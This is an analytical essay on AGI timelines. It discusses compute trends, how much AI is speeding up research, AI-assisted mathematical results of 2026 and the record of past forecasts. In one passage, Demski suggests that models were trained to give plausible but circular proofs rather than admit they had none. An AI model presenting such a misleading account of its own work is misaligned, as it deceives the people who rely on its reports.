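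In November 2026, Epoch AI judged that, overall, the current trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and a case study of Anthropic listed there concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first obstacle.

If spending on training eventually stops growing, training runs will grow only as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.5 a year at the recent rate. The table applies four growth paths to Davidson's central settings and to the even spread. Each path starts at the end of 2026, with Grok 4 as the largest run.

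| Growth of the largest training run | Davidson's prior: AGI by the end of 2036 | Even spread: AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout | 13% | 36% |
| 2.5-fold a year throughout | 8% | 21% |
| Fivefold a year to the end of 2030, then 1.5-fold | 7% | 20% |
| 1.5-fold a year throughout | 3.5% | 9% |

On the third path, about three-quarters of the ten-year chance falls in the four years before growth slows. The yearly chance then drops from about 1.4% in 2030 to 0.3% in 2031 under Davidson's prior, and from about 4% to 1% under the even spread. The slowdown would probably be more gradual. But a forecaster who accepts Shulman's argument should expect AGI either fairly soon or much later. If the expansion ends without AGI, the forecaster should move the remaining probability to distant dates.

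This drop also assumes that no other input starts growing quickly. Research effort could, if AI systems do more and more of the research.

### Whether AI is adding to research effort

AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, but this doesn't show how much faster they make progress. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* repeats a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but had not significantly sped up the company's AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had risen steadily, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing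 power and organisational investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI's help, so the index could have stayed steady even if AI contributed a lot. The October finding is evidence against an acceleration at Google DeepMind up to that point, but not against AI having become important to the work.

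The speed-up in overall AI progress is also smaller than the speed-up in programming. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress about 1.2-fold, at a time when the best public models had an 80% time horizon of a little over an hour. Engineering is only part of AI research, and better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data account for the rest. If algorithms account for 70% and AI makes them improve 1.3 times as fast, total progress speeds up about 1.2-fold.

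Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic, derived from METR's assessment, is the strongest evidence of a larger effect. It is compatible with Google DeepMind's finding, since the two companies may use AI differently and the evaluators looked at different evidence. The acceleration has not clearly appeared in public models. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general capabilities index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. That is much faster than the 6 points a year it measured for models without reasoning training, but the rate had not increased by early November 2026. Any acceleration of research at the companies could take some months to show up in the models they release.

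Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has published its first figures and plans to let outside evaluators check them.

The chance of AGI under Davidson's researcher-year prior depends more on whether AI's speed-up of research keeps growing than on how large it is today. Without help from AI, the prior gives about a 5% chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026. If AI multiplied the whole field's research effort by 1.7 and the multiplier then stayed there, the chance would rise only to about 7%, because the extra work would add a smaller and smaller percentage to the total research done. If AI instead made research effort double every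 year for the decade, the chance would be about 20%.

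## Whether current methods can supply new ideas

Davidson's researcher-year prior counts an hour of research the same whether a person or an AI does it. If AGI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet, and AI can't help find them, much of AI's extra effort will go into work that wasn't limiting progress.

In the earlier example with one to five missing ideas, each taking ten years to find on average, the chance of AGI within five years was 10%. That chance would rise to 49% if AI made new ideas arrive five times as often, but would stay at 10% if AI sped up only the engineering. The case for a prior favouring distant dates is therefore strongest if today's systems can't come up with new ideas. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the mathematics of 2026.

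### What would have counted as evidence before 2026

In the 2025 dialogue, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen distinguished between copying an idea and being its source, which includes reinventing a known idea without having encountered it. He argued that children mostly learn in the second way, working out for themselves what a chair is and attaching the word afterwards. He thought LLMs did not learn this way, and that people who ask whether AGI is near are really asking about the ability to originate ideas.

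He defines any truly new idea as original, so one from an AI would be evidence against his view. But children use the ability to have such ideas constantly and on everything they meet, so a few new ideas in one field would not refute him. He had already named a stricter test, which is whether an LLM can produce many interesting mathematical concepts by itself.

Demski agreed in 2025 that the models did badly on new problems. He could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with an LLM at length and find no mistakes. But it made basic errors when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unfamiliar way. If he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he typically got a plausible argument that assumed its own conclusion somewhere. Newer models still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot.

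He considered two explanations. Models might only be able to solve problems close to their training data, which would suggest longer timelines if the limit lasted. Or training might have pushed them so strongly towards satisfying requests that they produced a bad proof instead of stating that they had none. Better training could correct this. He thought the second explanation more likely for the failed proofs.

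### The mathematical results of 2026

| Month | Question | Answer | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Was Paul Erdős right about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart? | No | An OpenAI model |
| July | Does the Jacobian conjecture in algebra hold? | No, in three or more dimensions | Claude Fable, after a mathematician prompted the question |
| September | Can a smooth fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations break down? | Yes | An OpenAI model |
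| November | How few operations does a Fourier transform need in the standard linear-circuit model? | About n√(log n), below the familiar n log n | OpenAI |
| November | Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |
| December | Does every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space have a nontrivial closed invariant subspace? | No | An internal Anthropic model |

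OpenAI also released hundreds of results on October 6, most of them from a single prompt, according to press coverage summarized in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Demski's report of failed proofs no longer describes the best systems. His preferred explanation has held up better than the other, since a model that could handle only near-copies of textbook problems would not have solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

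Some of these results relied heavily on existing human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture using "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He still did not think any human should get credit for the solution itself.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI on related fluid problems. In September, Tao (2026) explained that they had extended a strategy developed by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. To build a flow that breaks down, one repeatedly adds small, fine ripples, and the coarser motion amplifies each new ripple until it takes over. Earlier versions needed an outside force that was not perfectly smooth, but Alpöge and Buckmaster made the method work with a smooth one. AI contributed significantly to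 the argument, but people supplied the strategy and spent weeks reworking the result.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as a rule that turns three complex numbers into three others. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart.

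The counterexample is short enough to check by hand. It consists of three polynomials of degree at most seven and sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao explains why a blind search would have been very unlikely to find it. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel for the map to satisfy the conjecture's condition, and the polynomials have far fewer coefficients to adjust.

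Mathematicians then worked out why it succeeds. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change to the pair moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root came from L. Different pairs can therefore give the same cubic only if they are far apart.

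This map has the right property, but it is defined on a set of pairs, and the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. The last step is to restrict the pairs so that polynomials can relabel them as points in that space. A suitable restriction exists, which Tao calls a miracle, and he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Mathematicians have multiplied polynomials for centuries, so the new idea was to see that this familiar operation would yield a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Human involvement seems to have been small. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) notes that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

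### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a particular function of complex numbers equals zero. It implies the best possible estimate of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and passes several independently written checkers.

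Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's version of the proof uses multiplicity, the number of times over that a function equals zero at a point. Differentiating a function reveals multiplicity, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

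Alpöge had been combining two different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a comparable situation for the real problem. This led to theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. A long chain of these lifts could stand in for multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, which Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that there were tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

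Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for months. Quanta Magazine observed that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed an expert's guidance. It is therefore weaker evidence that AI can work alone than the Jacobian counterexample is. On Alpöge's account, though, it is stronger evidence that AI can contribute ideas, because Claude's suggestions surprised a specialist who already knew where the argument was going.

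Others will find it hard to judge how original those suggestions were. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last. Experts told Quanta that Alpöge's outline made no sense to them. The invariant subspace counterexample is only five pages long, so mathematicians should be able to tell much sooner what is new in it.

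### What the proofs can show

Tao had given a useful standard in advance. In a March interview quoted in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

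If Tao was right about what the problem required, Claude and Alpöge must have found one or the other, and Alpöge's account suggests it was a connection. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In the 2025 dialogue, Demski used the term "deductive closure" for everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. He thought an AI able to reach most of it would surpass human experts at answering questions, even without the creativity that Benson-Tilsen had in mind.

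The results of 2026 show that AI can reach conclusions deep inside that closure that people had missed, but they can't show that it can go further, because every proof is a deduction from accepted axioms. New concepts matter mainly because they make some deductions easy to find. A finished proof may contain such a concept, or it may just be very long.

Toby Ord wrote this autumn, in an essay that Patel quotes, that AI systems had shown hardly any sign of being able to "ask powerful questions" or open up important new areas of mathematics. One likely reason is that such work is hard to reward in training. A computer can check a proof in hours or days, but people can judge a new definition only by how it is later used. When Patel interviewed the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson in June, they discussed how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

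Solving a problem may even make the missing concepts harder to find. In early September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct practical use, so much of the problem's value lay in what people would have learned by solving it.

Skill at proofs might also not carry over to other work. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote Buckmaster calling the September events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and its victory did not lead to general intelligence. The comparison is imperfect because Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. But Williams thinks AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

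### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, or more. On November 13 he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in September 2026 one solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's point about powerful questions but draws the opposite lesson, because AI made this progress without being able to ask them.

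He also argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a new theory more than a long list of answers. AI companies want a training method that works, even if no one can explain it. An AI that tries many combinations of known ideas would therefore be more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because the main ingredients were already known. If so, an AI good at connecting existing ideas might have saved two years. But Patel chose an invention whose ingredients turned out to be available, so his example doesn't show how many of the remaining advances can also be made from existing ideas.

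Patel also cites signs that AI companies already rely on AI for research. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure researchers' use of AI, which may rise much faster than the pace of discovery.

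He expects automated research to fit as much progress into one year as there was between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6, which is about six times the usual pace. METR's main estimate for Anthropic in October was about twice the earlier pace, so his forecast requires the speed-up to grow a good deal more.

### Whether experiments can replace proof checkers

Patel's argument depends on AI research providing feedback somewhat like a proof checker's. Experiments on learning methods are slower than a proof checker and sometimes give wrong results.

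Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 changes to a training method and ten of them help. A perfect checker would pick out only those ten. An experiment that passes 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the useless ones would leave about 8 helpful changes among 500 useless ones. Testing those that passed twice more, and keeping only the ones that pass both times, would leave about 5 helpful changes and 1 useless one.

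The two extra rounds add only about 5% to the number of experiments, so random errors are a manageable problem. A bigger problem is that each of the first 10,000 tests uses chips and time. Repeating a test doesn't help if its result is wrong in the same way every time. For example, a change might always work in small models and fail in large ones, or improve a score without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure.

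Cindy Wu raised the second possibility in reply to Patel's essay, arguing that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without cheating. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, researchers can measure how well it predicts text it has never seen. He adds that improvements found on narrow tests often carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

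He also describes a study in which he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which suggests that automated researchers could improve it without expertise in every subject.

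This is a good reply for improving the current kind of model. It is less convincing for abilities that current models lack, because a measure of text prediction may not show whether a new method would let a system learn from a week at work. Wu's objection still applies to those abilities until somebody finds a measure that can show this.

### What AI systems still learn badly

Patel has not dropped his earlier criticism that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are. He had argued this for a year and a half, and in late November he still thought models were worse than people at almost everything. He remarked that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but could not work as his video editor.

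Models still learn poorly from few examples. People pick up an unfamiliar video game quickly, and Patel considers this ability one of the main differences between them and current AI. Demski suggested in 2025 that such weaknesses might shrink as models grow, since larger models generally learn more from the same data. If so, companies could narrow the gap by building larger models, without a new idea, though Patel still saw the gap after models had grown for more than another year.

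A new video editor learns on the job by making mistakes, hearing what the employer wants and gradually improving. None of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, reported seeing nothing like the progress Patel describes. Continual training might help, but Benson-Tilsen has argued that current training methods would add knowledge without letting a system quickly form new concepts or rework old ones.

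Erdil told Patel that he expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. A person can learn to fold a new kind of garment after seeing it done once or twice, so the number of demonstrations a robot needs would be as informative as its speed.

### Who finds the next method

People who doubt that current methods are enough now make a narrower case than they did in 2025. Ord concedes that AI is starting to automate proof, and claims only that there is little evidence of the abilities that come before proof, such as choosing the question. Wu's concern is defining the goals of research. But Benson-Tilsen still makes the strongest claim, that important ideas about intelligence are missing.

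Patel agrees with much of this. He thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities, and some of the tests he proposes are meant to work for any approach to AI, including ones nobody has tried. He disagrees with Benson-Tilsen about whether AI built with current methods can find better ones. The mathematics of 2026 is good evidence that it can if the missing ideas, like the transformer, are made from known ingredients, but only weak evidence if they need concepts nobody has yet.

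Several future results would help to decide between these views:

- An AI trained only on text written before 1700 might work out general relativity. Patel proposes this as a measure of progress, and it also suits Benson-Tilsen's definition, under which reinventing an idea counts as originality. Easier versions, with a later cut-off date and a smaller discovery, would be informative much sooner.
- Mathematicians may find a new concept inside the Riemann proof, which Alpöge expects people to simplify massively. If the simplified proof turns out to be a long combination of known techniques, it would support Ord's description of what AI can do.
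- Mathematicians might start to work on questions and definitions that AI proposed without guidance. A steady supply of these would meet the test that Benson-Tilsen set in 2025.
- An AI might learn unfamiliar games about as quickly as a person, without having practised on very similar ones. If AI systems also found the training method that made this possible, Patel's argument would be much stronger.
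- Research at the leading companies might become almost fully automated while the same weaknesses in learning remained for several years. That would be strong evidence that AI was speeding up work on known methods and that the ideas needed for AGI lay elsewhere.

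## How past forecasts have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed without a machine that can do all human work. In the 2020s, however, AI has often reached particular abilities sooner than forecasters expected.

### Early optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but they still can't.

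The roboticist Hans Moravec used a method closer to modern trend extrapolation. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain's capacity at about 10 trillion operations per second, a hundredth of the figure Erdil used. He extrapolated the fall in the price of computing and expected a supercomputer to match a human by 2010. The trend continued as he expected, and supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations per second in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to make them intelligent. Moravec later gave a date of about 2040 for human-level robots.

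In *AI Timelines*, Cotra said in 2023 that Moravec was still "looking super good", because only the forecasters who focused on computing power had come close to predicting when AI would start to get interesting.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster was writing. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate it.

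Failed forecasts are a reason to distrust confident early dates, but they can't show that late dates are better. Until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only if its date has passed. Forecasts made in 1970 that AGI would take 60 or 200 years have not yet been proved wrong.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasts of specific abilities can be wrong in either direction. From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions). They made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

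The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
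| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But a single misjudgement about the pace of AI could have produced all four mistakes, so they are not independent.

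The same people were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.6 million. So the participants were not too cautious about technology in general, and a forecaster who assumed that hard engineering always runs late would have done well on hydrogen but badly on AI.

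Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat extending the trend either.

This is the best evidence that trends predict better than judgement over a few years. It is weaker evidence about AGI, partly because the rules benefited from questions about quantities that change slowly and unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that predicts no change would also be right about AGI every year until the year it arrived.

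The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and participants' estimates of long-term risks, so the tournament is little help in choosing between early and late dates for AGI.

In one question that is still open, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1%, and AI experts gave it 9%, though only five experts answered. For 2050, the figures were about 21% and 46%.

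### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast how AI would advance in 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

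| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults to fix | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

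Benchmark scores were close to the forecasts overall, but revenue was almost twice as high as forecast. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure for revenue, which explains part of the error. But many of them expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only about $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

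People who expected AGI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. One reason is that a forecaster can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor measure of the distance to AGI. Epoch AI identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, so accurate benchmark forecasts can't show which of them is right about AGI.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This is the reverse of the usual view that AI does well on tests but disappoints in practical use.

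Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much a prediction depends on which part of a trend one extends. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. She later calculated that the trend since 2019 implied about 16 hours by then, the trend since 2024 about 43, and the trend within 2025 about 54. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided that her median was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours.

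METR's November result of up to 27 hours for public models is much closer to her first forecast than to her second. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to new, harder tasks and companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, her January forecast looks reasonable after ten months, though it had looked clearly wrong after two.

### Early dates and *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo has the longest public record among people who expect AGI soon. In 2021, when his median forecast for AGI was 2029, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". The story is evidence that he understood the direction of AI development well, but it did not test his 2029 date.

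The earliest dates Kokotajlo considered possible for AGI have passed. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, he could easily picture it arriving in 2025. He also admitted that he had wrongly assumed at least one company would wholeheartedly pursue the fastest route to AGI, and he thought this mistake accounted for a few years' delay. Cotra had made a similar error about language-model products, which did not reach the quality she had imagined for 2021 until 2023. Yet she counted Kokotajlo among the few people whose recorded views in 2020 had been more accurate than her own, both on how developers would build transformative AI and on how fast it would progress.

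Other early forecasts have failed, or soon will if AGI does not arrive. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come within two years. According to Forethought, Dario Amodei thought in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that something similar would almost certainly come by 2030 at the latest.

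*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* graded eight of the essay's main predictions in mid-2026. Three were on track, two were open and two were too early to grade. One, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong.

How much a missed date should count against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave it. Suppose one forecaster gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and another gave 5%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the first will have given that result a 60% chance and the second 95%, a ratio of about 1.6. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then give the second about 61% of the weight, which is a modest shift. A forecaster who had given a 95% chance of AGI by that date would lose almost all credibility.

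*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough for its authors to grade against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best system fell well short, at 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The authors also concluded that AI had sped up software research less than they thought when they wrote the scenario.

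By August, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, since the second grading left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The project said its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. It had also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that this had happened.

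At 75% of the predicted pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027. The most disputed part of the scenario is the rapid acceleration that follows, but the graded predictions cover only the years before it. A forecaster who expected similar progress in 2025 and 2026 and then a long slowdown would have received about the same grade.

### Forecasters who revise together

Within five years, the average prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus for the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to a chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Forethought reproduces.

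Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have shifted too, but they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the dates were 2164 and 2116. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. The gap between the two wordings is larger than the change between surveys for either one, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the date.

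An average forecast can also change because different people answer. Tracking individual forecasters avoids this problem, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually complete records. The table uses a history compiled by the AI Futures Project. Its April 2026 row comes from the project's later statement that both forecasters' medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
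|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some entries are approximate. The project inferred Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 figure was for the point after which people could no longer change the outcome.

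Kokotajlo made his largest revision during 2020. Since then his median has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, so the expected wait has shrunk from ten years to about three. Lifland's median came 29 years closer between 2021 and April 2025, and Erdil's moved about 23 years earlier between 2023 and 2026. Cotra's median moved from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022 and 2036 in 2023.

Forecasters who handle evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If the same people keep moving their forecasts earlier, they probably reacted too slowly at the start. By this standard, Kokotajlo has done best since 2020. But a steady forecast can still be wrong, and the date he predicted has not passed yet.

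AGI forecasts have moved both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) followed people who had forecast AGI at least twice. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts to earlier dates, and during 2025 most moved them to later ones. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The chart's author had to judge which definitions of AGI were similar enough to include, and grouped the forecasts into four dates.

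According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, forecasts moved later in 2025 because more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from giving them longer to think. Companies could not repeat that increase without far more chips, so analysts expected progress to slow, but it then sped up.

Forecasters revise their dates in the same direction partly because they see the same evidence, such as each new METR result, and partly because they influence one another. Lifland says he moved to 2038 partly because he thought further about Cotra's revision, and to 2035 partly because he spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him. In August 2025, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he put his median at the end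 of 2029.

A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* found Cotra's 2022 revision suspicious because she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation rather than events, yet it moved in the same direction as opinion around her. But she made the revision before ChatGPT was released, so she was not just following the excitement that came afterwards.

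Shared errors make agreement less informative than it looks. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, and nobody can until AGI arrives, but the histories of Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that it is high. The same problem affects groups that expect late dates. A commenter on Toner's essay described a room full of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI would soon replace them. Their agreement is not independent evidence either.

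### The June 2026 expert panel

The most careful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April 20 to May 11.

The panel's AGI must be on sale, and it must meet two conditions:

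- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. It then asked for the date, assuming this happens. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

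Reports of the panel's 2050 date can mislead, because that date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each probability by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall even-odds date around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

Even so, the panel expects AGI much sooner than Davidson's prior implies. It puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about the same level as his central estimate for 2100. The panel's figures imply an annual hazard rate of under 2% until 2039 and a little under 3% from then until 2065. Kokotajlo's distribution from January 2026 implied about 10% to 15% until 2037.

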